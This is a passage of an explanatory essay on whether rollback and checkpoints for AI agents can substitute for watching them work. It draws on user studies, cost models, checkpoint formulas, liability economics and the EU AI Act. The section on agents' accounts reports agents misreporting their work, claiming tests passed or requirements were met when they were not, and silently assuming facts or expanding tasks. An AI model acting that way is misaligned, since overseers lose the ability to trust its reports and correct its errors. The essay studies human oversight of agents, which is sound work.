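Longer delays have had mixed effects. *A Study of User Behavior in Problemsolving with an Interactive Computer* (Seven, Boehm and Watson, 1971) gave 20 people a planning problem on an early interactive computer and locked 12 of them out for a time after each set of results. Those who had to wait five minutes did better work in less time than those with free access. An eight-minute wait was disruptive, especially for experienced users. The groups were small, but the result is relevant because an agent's turn also makes its user wait. The wait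 may help Ines if she spends it thinking about the customer table, but it probably won't if she spends it answering email.

More planning doesn't always improve results. Chambers (2006), in *Interfaces to Encourage Look-ahead*, required people to enter three moves at a time in the eight-puzzle, which didn't improve their solutions and may have made them worse. When a scoreboard rewarded people for looking further ahead, they needed fewer moves and took no longer overall. Chambers also found that a delay helped in puzzles about pouring water between jars, but less than in earlier studies, because people adapted to it. Making undo slightly awkward on purpose might therefore make a product's users more careful at first but only annoy them later.

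Chambers also reviews several studies in which planning ahead helped little or not at all. In one, people moved a stack of discs between pegs. Those who planned first did better with four discs, which take at least 15 moves, but not with five, which take at least 31. They had only 15 seconds to plan, so they may have run out of time. In other puzzles, people who had planned poorly could work out the rest from what they saw on the screen.

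This last finding makes it harder to draw conclusions about watching, because planning happens before an action and watching happens during it, so someone who does less of one may do more of the other. A player who tries a move and takes it back has to look at the result to know whether it helped. Someone working with an agent would similarly make a short request, look quickly at the outcome and make another request, which resembles the 20-second turns in SWE-chat. Tang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that developers rarely give complete instructions at the start and usually refine them turn by turn. In their own study, they attribute 15% of the breakdowns to unclear, incomplete or inconsistent instructions.

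Trying things out works well when the result appears immediately. It is riskier when Ines gives a vague instruction and the agent spends an hour on its own interpretation. The puzzle players also made every move themselves, so none of these experiments shows how closely people watch someone else's moves.

### Do people judge reversible results more critically?

Easy reversal might also affect how people look at finished work. In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) recruited 64 Harvard students for a photography course. Each student took 12 photographs, chose two to print in a darkroom, and then had to give one of the prints away.

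The researchers randomly divided the students into two groups and told one that their choice was final. The other group could swap the prints within the next few days, and the experimenter promised to phone them before sending the unwanted print to England. Some students predicted how much they would like the print they kept, and others reported how much they liked it two and nine days later.

Students who could change their minds liked their prints less. Students who made predictions had not expected the option to make a difference. In a later study with art posters, most participants wanted the option to change their choice, although it made people less satisfied.

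Gilbert and Ebert attribute this to people making the best of what they can't change. Someone who can't return a small sports car learns to enjoy its size, while a buyer who can still return it keeps examining its faults. If people treat an agent's work the same way, being able to roll it back could make them more critical reviewers, which would partly make up for paying less attention during the run. Ines, for example, might examine her new folders more closely if she knows she can restore the old ones.

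But the experiment measured how much people liked something, not whether they noticed errors. A person can dislike a folder layout and still miss that a customer's phone number has disappeared. The students also had only two photographs to compare, both their own. Someone who returns to sixty tool calls may never look at the part that is wrong, even if they feel critical of the work.

### What a direct test would need

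To test this directly, researchers could give people the same agent and tasks, provide checkpoints to only half the people, and plant a few errors in the agent's work. They could then record how often people look at the run, how soon they stop it, and which errors they find afterward. They would also need a group whose checkpoints cover only some of the changes, because the greatest danger may be that people relax about everything when a checkpoint restores only their files.

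*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) offers a method that could do part of this. It uses a recorded session to work out what the user wanted and why they objected, then has a language model play that user with a different agent. Across 89 sessions, the simulated users' replies were closer to the real users' than those of three other simulators were. In a separate study, 16 people saw their own sessions replayed with three agents, and 14 changed how they ranked the agents.

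Both parts of the study varied the agent, but researchers could use the same approach to vary the undo feature and see whether the simulated user asks for a rollback or a correction. The approach would be much less useful for studying attention, because the simulated user reads and replies to every turn as soon as it ends, whereas Ines might be out getting coffee. Testing whether undo makes users stay away longer requires real people with other things to do.

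## Can people judge finished work well enough?

Ines comes back from her coffee and has to decide whether to keep the agent's work. If she misses a mistake, she won't press the restore button, however well it works. Many people rely on this kind of review. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched agents in real time and mostly checked the finished output. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed agent systems in which 74% depended mainly on human evaluation.

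After a run, Ines usually has four things to look at.

| What she can check | What it shows about the phone numbers | What she could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Changed files | The code now uses one phone column | The numbers that disappeared from the database |
| Test results | The ordering page still works | Anything that nobody wrote a test for |
| The agent's summary | The agent merged the two columns | Mistakes the agent overlooked or misreported |
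| The log | The exact database command | One bad command among sixty tool calls |

### Changed files

Most coding tools can display a diff, a list of the lines that a change added and removed. *SWE-chat* shows that developers discard a lot of what they find there. Only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote survived into commits. People deleted about 30%, and the agents had rewritten most of the rest. In 92 of the 100 deletions that the researchers checked, the code didn't reappear in the commit in any form.

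In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, 65.0% survived. The researchers say the code may have been better, or people may have examined it less closely. They also ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for patterns associated with security flaws, before and after each commit. The commits from these sessions introduced 0.47 findings per 1,000 lines, about 3.8 times the rate for code that people wrote themselves (0.12). The rate for code that people and agents wrote together was 0.15.

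The low rate for joint work suggests that human involvement helps, which would fit the explanation about scrutiny. But the projects where people hand over whole tasks may differ from those where they write code themselves, and a Semgrep finding isn't always a real vulnerability.

Large changes are harder to review. A reviewer with 20 minutes can spend 24 seconds on each line of a 50-line change, but only about one second on each line of a 1,000-line change. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, note that earlier research linked a change's size and its spread across files to how well reviewers find defects. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that larger changes by agents attract more reviews and comments. Those counts measure reviewers' effort, not how quickly their accuracy falls as changes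 get bigger.

### When the tests pass

Tests can check finished work quickly, but only the behavior they cover. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied tests in two, and passed them despite containing a defect in the other two. The researchers had warned all participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

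Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

One task was to calculate a customer's balance from charges and refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again didn't necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund did, because the balance should have been zero but wasn't. The researchers traced how far people got with each hidden defect.

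| Stage reached | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects by less targeted means, one of them by reading the code. Nearly everyone did some extra checking, but they often checked the wrong thing. A person who can roll back only needs to recognize a defect, not repair it. By that standard, the success rate would rise from 39% to about 45%.

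Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though each group had only six or seven people. Participants also improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done. The share of defects fixed ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the results depend heavily on which defects the researchers planted.

Before the agent starts, Ines could count the customers who have two different phone numbers, then check afterward that both numbers are still there. This takes a minute, but she has to realize beforehand that the merge could lose numbers.

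### When the agent's account is wrong

The agent's summary is the easiest thing to read, but it may be false. Tang and colleagues found that 22.58% of the breakdowns in their 20,574 sessions involved an agent misreporting its work. Typically, the agent announced success too early. Some agents said that tests or a deployment had succeeded, but the developer's next message showed that they hadn't. In more than a quarter of the misreporting cases, the agent had also broken an explicit instruction, for example by reporting that it had met a requirement when the relevant file was missing.

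The 22.58% is a share of breakdowns, not of all summaries, and most turns involve no breakdown. But the study counted only breakdowns that developers noticed and complained about, so it left out every false report that developers believed. Breakdowns became less frequent over the period studied, while misreporting made up a growing share of them.

Ines could compare the summary with the log. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people did this with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. In the first of three studies, each with 12 people, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of those ten, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three of those participants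 noticed.

Participants found the logs long and repetitive. In the second study, those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The third study tested a clearer display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with it, compared with 35 of 48 using the ordinary log. They found errors somewhat faster, but when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 using the ordinary log. The groups were small, but a clearer display may mostly make Ines feel more certain.

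### Do reviewers stay careful?

In shared projects, a developer or an agent usually proposes changes in a pull request, which other people can examine before merging. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents. Reviewers approved 27.9% in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79.

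Reviewers may have become less careful, or the agents' code may have improved. The study didn't measure code quality, so it can't rule out improvement. However, approval rose much more with a reviewer's own experience than with the date, which suggests that better agents weren't the whole explanation. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), found that the effect remained after accounting for the size of each change.

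By contrast, Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the rate for people's own pull requests. But for 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only reviewer was the developer who had started the agent. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if that developer's review counts as independent, and less if it doesn't.

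Even a recorded human review may involve little evaluation. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests. In projects where both agents and people submitted pull requests, people reviewed about 30% of each kind. But 26% of human comments on the agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, compared with 2% on people's pull requests.

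### Can automated reviewers help?

Of the agent pull requests that got a review, 59% had only AI reviewers. AI reviewers seem most useful for familiar mistakes. In one experiment in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as an off-by-one error in pagination, in every run. For bugs that require domain knowledge, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model. Each experiment used only five short functions with one bug apiece, so these percentages are weak evidence of how well AI reviewers do on real projects.

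An automated reviewer would probably catch it if the agent's code skipped the last customer in the table. It might not flag the deletion of the work-number column, because the code doesn't show that couriers need both numbers. If Ines writes down that both numbers must be kept for every customer, the reviewer can check the code against that requirement.

### An error found after 45 days

Some mistakes go unnoticed in every review until somebody needs the missing information. In 16 of the 30 incidents that Yan reconstructed, people noticed the problem only after damage had occurred.

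Suppose Ines's hosting company takes a snapshot of her database every night and keeps it for 30 days. The agent merges the phone columns on March 1, so the last snapshot with both numbers is from February 28. Ines's options depend on when she notices.

| Ines notices on | The February 28 snapshot | Effect of restoring her oldest available snapshot from February 28 or later |
|---|---|---|
| March 2 | Still available | Numbers return; two days of orders disappear |
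| March 25 | Still available | Numbers return; more than three weeks of orders disappear |
| April 15 | Expired on March 30 | Numbers stay missing; about a month of orders disappears |

By April 15, 45 days after the change, the oldest snapshot is from March 16 and already contains the merged column, so she can't recover the numbers from any of her 30 snapshots. She would have to look in old emails and delivery labels, or ask her customers.

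With a separate copy from February 28, she could run a conditional reverse update, which skips any row that someone has changed since. If 80 customers had two numbers and ten of them have since updated their details, the update would restore 70 and leave ten for her to check by hand. She would also have to change any code written since March 1 that expects a single phone column, and none of this would make up for deliveries that have already failed.

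In case she discovers a problem late, Ines could save an extra copy of her customer table before each major change and keep it for perhaps a year. This would take far less storage than keeping every nightly snapshot that long.

### Would watching have caught more?

Reviewing finished work has an advantage over watching the agent, because the reviewer can test the result as a whole. For example, Ines can place a test order and count the phone numbers.

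Someone watching may also step in too soon. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors that agents made in web and desktop tasks. The agents corrected 725 of them (52%) without help, often within a few steps. A person who stopped the agent at every error would therefore have interrupted unnecessarily about half the time. In one case, an agent typed a departure airport into the browser's address bar, noticed the mistake on the next step and reopened the airline's website.

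The rate was 55% in desktop tasks and 33% in web tasks, though the two sets of tasks used different models. "Corrected" means only that the agent got past that error, so it may still have failed the task. An agent that emails the wrong customer and then the right one counts as having corrected its error, but the wrong customer still has the email.

Checking afterward also allows more time. *RIDAR* (2026) describes an automated system that looks for breaches of research integrity by AI research agents. The version that runs during the work skips a second check to respond quickly, and misses some violations that the slower version finds later.

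However, someone watching the agent work can see an assumption that the final answer hides. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Only two of the 12 participants noticed, and one happened to be looking at the screen at the right moment. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against waiting for the final diff when an agent may have quietly expanded the task early.

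The closest direct comparison uses AI models as supervisors instead of people. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) simulated the back office of an online shop and let a supervisor replace one of an agent's actions, after which the agent continued alone. The supervisor's score was how much the replacement raised the agent's success rate compared with repeating the original action from the same point. In some trials, the supervisor saw the complete record of a failed run. In others, it followed the run step by step and could intervene once, just before an irreversible action such as a refund.

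GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best of 13 models at correcting finished runs but the weakest of the five tested as live supervisors, where it scored 14.5 points lower on the same runs. A model that is good at explaining failures may therefore not be good at preventing them. But the live task was also harder, because the supervisor could act at fewer points and wasn't told whether the run would fail. The models reviewing finished runs were told that each one had failed, whereas Ines has to find that out for herself.

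## When does reversal cost less than supervision?

Watching and reviewing both let some errors through, so the better choice depends on how much effort each takes and how much harm the remaining errors do. To compare the two with a simple model, suppose Ines can either watch a run from start to finish or leave and review the work afterward.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| w | Cost of one minute of watching | $1 |
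| T | Length of the run in minutes | 40 |
| p | Chance that the run contains a serious error | 0.1 |
| d | Chance that watching prevents the error's harm | 0.8 |
| H | Harm if nobody repairs the error | $1,000 |
| v | Cost of reviewing the finished work | $10 |
| s | Chance that Ines finds the error and can reverse it | 0.95 or 0.5 |
| r + k | Cost of restoring the earlier state (r) and redoing the work (k) | $30 |

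Expected cost of watching = wT + p(1 − d)H

Expected cost of review = v + p[s(r + k) + (1 − s)H]

If Ines watches, she spends time on every run and still suffers the harm from errors she fails to stop. Reviewing takes less of her time, but after a serious error she must either restore and try again or suffer the full harm.

- Watching: 40 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000 = $60
- Review with s = 0.95: 10 + 0.1 × (28.50 + 50) = $17.85
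- Review with s = 0.5: 10 + 0.1 × (15 + 500) = $61.50

The costs are equal when s is about 0.52, so Ines can stop watching if she would find and reverse slightly more than half of the serious errors. She might not manage that, since participants in the hidden-defect coding experiment recognized or fixed about 45% of the defects. At that rate, review would cost about $66 even if she could reverse every error she found.

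But 80% may be too optimistic for watching. In the simulated back office that Canale and Soulis built, five AI supervisors raised the success rate of runs headed for failure by only 31 to 46 percentage points. If Ines did as well as the best of them, watching would cost $94, and review would be cheaper at any s above about 0.16. An equally good AI supervisor at $2 per run would reduce the cost of watching to $56. The five supervisors also intervened in one to eight of the 25 runs that would have succeeded anyway. These interventions did no measurable harm, but false alarms would cost more if each one called Ines back to her desk.

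When the possible harm is very large, the cost of anyone's time hardly matters. With H at $100,000, s has to exceed about 0.8, the same as d, so Ines should choose whichever method deals with more of the errors. If fewer than about 4% of runs contain a serious error, the extra $30 Ines spends on watching prevents less than $30 of expected harm, and she would do better to leave even if she could restore nothing.

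### Costs the model leaves out

At the same prices, Ines would pay $620 to watch a ten-hour run, and would pay it every time. A rollback at the end could waste most of a day, but only when a run failed. With s at 0.95, restoring and redoing the work would have to cost about $6,400 before review cost as much as watching. If half of all runs went wrong, that figure would fall to $1,400, and a missed deadline could easily cost more than that.

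The model also treats v and s as separate numbers, although a more thorough review finds more errors. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) assumes that early checks catch the obvious errors and that finding deeper errors requires costly work, such as repeating a calculation or consulting an expert. In the example, each additional percentage point of s saves Ines 97 cents, so she should keep checking until the next point costs more than that.

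Some reviewers don't adjust their effort so smoothly. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment with 540 sessions in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked AI-written drafts against company statements. Almost every review checked either everything or nothing, and the switch came near the point where both options took the same expected time. At an error rate of 5%, where a full check took 27 minutes and skipping it took an expected 30, 54% of reviews covered every line. Skipping the check makes sense if the reviewer knows that errors are rare, but Ines would have to guess. If she guessed wrong, s would be zero without her realizing it.

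Errors can also spread when later actions build on earlier ones that nobody reviewed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this in a formula for the share of actions that an agent should take without review:

a* = (c − h) / (2βh)

Here c is the cost of reviewing one action, h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β measures how strongly errors spread. If errors don't spread, the best policy is to review every action or none, but if they do, it can be best to review only some. In the paper's examples, an agent should take 78% of its actions without review when h is about a third of c, 8% when h is 80% of c, and none when h is greater than c. These figures come from a conceptual model, not from data.

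*When Agents Act Unwatched* argues that supervising an agent less moves the work of checking elsewhere. Someone has to decide beforehand what the agent may do, keep records during the run, and handle any disputes later. A full comparison would include that time, the cost of backups, and harm to other people. If a customer waits at home for a chair that never comes, Ines may not count the customer's lost day when she decides whether to watch the agent.

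### How often should a harness save?

How much work a rollback destroys depends partly on how recent the last good checkpoint is. Operators of large computers have long used a rule that J. W. Young published in 1974:

Best interval = √(2 × cost of one checkpoint × mean time between failures)

Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, derive the best interval between checkpoints from the time lost per failure. Longer intervals mean less time spent saving, but a failure destroys half an interval of work on average. The total time lost is smallest when these two losses are equal. If a checkpoint takes one second and the system fails once an hour on average, the best interval is √(2 × 1 × 3,600), or about 85 seconds. With a 30-second checkpoint, the best interval is almost eight minutes.

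Small departures from the rule waste little time. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes training a language model on 504 graphics processors, with an average of 56.2 hours between failures. In one phase, the operators saved every 81.5 minutes, 1.4 times the best interval. Saving and failures together took up 1.82% of the time, compared with a theoretical minimum of 1.72%.

Young's rule assumes that people or software notice a failure at once, which is reasonable for a crash but not for a missing phone number. Saxena and colleagues calculate that if detection takes longer than the usual best checkpoint interval, the interval should be slightly longer than the detection delay. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) finds instead that the rule remains approximately right however long detection takes.

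The second answer is more convincing. Saxena and colleagues round the delay down to a whole number of intervals, so their formula counts no loss from a two-minute delay if the interval is slightly over two minutes. But the work done during those two minutes is lost however often the system saves, so the delay shouldn't affect the spacing between checkpoints. It does affect how long old copies must be kept.

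A harness can also check the agent's work each time it saves a checkpoint, and roll back to the last good one if the check fails. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* that if each step has a small chance ε of going wrong, and a check takes as much work as c steps, the best number of steps between checks is roughly √(c/ε).

They tested a more exact version of the formula with GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 arithmetic steps, where about 4.9% of steps went wrong. Without checks, 51 of 100 chains came out right. In a separate test with a check every four steps, 99 of 100 came out right, and the total work equaled about 25 steps. When a check took as much work as 16 steps, a single check at the end required the least total work, which amounts to after-the-fact review. However, a program did the checking without mistakes, and Ines can't count on being that reliable.

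### The value of waiting

A checkpoint lets Ines either accept the work or go back. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines how much such options are worth, using the choice of whether to develop a wilderness area when nobody yet knows how valuable it would be to preserve it. Development is irreversible, while waiting may bring better information. Preservation is therefore worth more to someone who considers the chance to learn than to someone who ignores it. Economists call the difference quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible action.

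For example, Ines's agent proposes closing an old order archive, which would save $200 but permanently delete the records. There is a 10% chance the tax office will ask for them by December, and failing to produce them would cost her $1,500. Keeping the archive open until then costs $20.

- Close it now: 200 − 0.1 × 1,500 = $50
- Wait, and close it only if nobody has asked: 0.9 × 200 − 20 = $160

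Closing the archive now has a positive expected value, so an agent choosing only between closing it and keeping it might go ahead, even though waiting is worth $110 more.

Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. The tax office's request fits that assumption, but other information comes only from acting. Ines may not learn whether customers like a new checkout page until the agent publishes it, and since she can restore the old page, she has little reason to wait. Delay is also pointless if nobody uses it to learn anything, such as when Ines holds an email overnight and sends it in the morning without reading it.

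### Rules beforehand or liability afterward?

Governments trying to prevent accidents face a similar choice between regulating an activity in advance and letting victims sue for damages later. Visscher (2006), in *Monitoring and Supervision in the Economic Analysis of Safety and Security*, divides legal intervention into three stages. The state can physically prevent an act, penalize it whether or not it causes harm, as with a speeding ticket, or make people pay for the harm they cause. Approval and interruption resemble the first stage, and review followed by repair resembles the last.

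Wittman (1977) described this as a choice between monitoring inputs and monitoring outputs. According to Kessler's summary of the argument in *Regulation vs. Litigation* (2010), lawsuits become less attractive when tracing an injury to its cause costs more than monitoring precautions. An agent's work can have the same problem. Ines could check a database command in a minute, but if a courier calls the wrong number weeks later, she may need a day to find out why.

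Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors that should decide the choice between liability and regulation. Each has a rough counterpart for AI agents.

| Shavell's factor | Counterpart for an agent |
|---|---|
| Whether the authorities or the people involved know more about the risk | Whether Ines can judge an action better from the request or from the result |
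| Whether the person responsible could pay for all the harm | Whether a rollback or refund could repair all the harm |
| Whether victims would sue | Whether anyone would notice the error |
| Administrative costs | The cost of approving every action, compared with repairing only the bad ones |

The second and third factors together correspond roughly to s, which can be very low. Kessler cites a study of New York hospitals in which only one in fifteen patients injured through negligence received compensation.

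The analogy to liability is limited because liability works partly through deterrence. A driver who expects to pay for an accident may slow down, but an agent doesn't pay for its mistakes, so the prospect of a rollback gives it no similar reason to take care. Repair therefore has to justify its cost solely through the harm it removes.

Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) finds that neither liability nor regulation is always better, and that using both is generally best because regulators lack perfect information and some people who cause harm escape paying for it. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) likewise finds that advance regulation can correct some of the failings of negligence law when there is uncertainty.

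But applying both to the same risk can be wasteful. Kessler describes research on a 1988 US program that sharply reduced vaccine makers' liability while safety regulation continued. Prices fell, and safety didn't change. Similarly, if Ines approves every file edit and then reviews all the files, the second review may add little protection.

### A mixed policy

These arguments support different controls for different parts of a run.

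| Part of the run | Control | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to files and data that Ines can restore | Let the agent act, then review | s can be high, and r + k is small |
| Irreversible steps, such as emails and some payments | Approval beforehand | s is close to zero |
| Runs that waste resources or spread harm | Interruption | Every further minute adds to k or H |

Return to the 40-minute run and suppose half of its serious errors are irreversible. Review finds 95% of the others, and Ines can reverse those. Review alone would cost about $64, slightly more than watching. Now suppose the run has two irreversible steps, approving each one costs $1 of her time, and approval prevents 80% of the irreversible errors. The total falls to about $26:

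10 + 2 + 0.1 × [0.5 × (0.95 × 30 + 0.05 × 1,000) + 0.5 × 0.2 × 1,000] ≈ $26

The harness can stop a run automatically when it reaches a time limit or when the agent keeps repeating the same action, so interruption doesn't require Ines to watch.

The saving from this policy depends on there being few irreversible steps. The modeling in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) suggests that d would fall from approval fatigue if the agent asked for approval hundreds of times. When Waghmare and Sufi sorted the actions of customer-service and office agents by reversibility, the number of requests hardly changed, so the policy would probably save less in such work than in coding.

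Some irreversible actions also have to happen before anyone has time to approve them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls reversibility the most important criterion for automating an action because it "converts an error into a cost". But the paper considers whether a competent person has time to review the action, too. If no one does, someone has to decide in advance whether to let the agent act alone or forbid the action.

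The policy can change as evidence accumulates. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that prove reliable. In the model, greater reliability means a lower p, which makes each approval worth less. *Revisable by Design* notes that once an agent has taken an action that can only be compensated for, nobody can avoid the cost of reversing it. Developers can lower that cost only beforehand, for instance by adding a cancellation function to the tool or moving irreversible steps to the end of the workflow.

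### Would this satisfy the EU AI Act?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit assessment. Ines's shop agent would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that ranked job applicants for her could.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee such a system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The article lists these requirements separately, so a product that offers only undo might not comply. The two functions can also depend on each other. If an agent stops halfway through moving files, the harness may have to roll back the completed moves before the state is safe.

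The same list requires that overseers be able to monitor the system and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output. It doesn't require anyone to watch constantly. The abilities apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. This seems to leave room for a mixed policy, provided someone can receive alerts and stop the run.

Article 14 doesn't explain what to do when an output can't be reversed. If the hiring agent emails rejections, restoring its ranking won't recall the emails. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that irreversible actions require controls during the run, such as confirmation prompts. It also proposes that an agent waiting for approval continue with steps that don't depend on the held action, so that approval would delay less of the work. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) is more doubtful, warning that emergency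 stops and rollbacks may not work for agents and that effective oversight can be burdensome enough to defeat the purpose of autonomy.

Companies still have time to design these controls, because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The law firm Cooley reports that the amendment took effect on July 27, 2026. The European Commission's consolidated text from that date marks no changes to the wording of Article 14. For the uses listed in Annex III of the act, including hiring, the rules now apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026, according to the National Law Review. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a starting date of August 2, 2028, a year later than planned.
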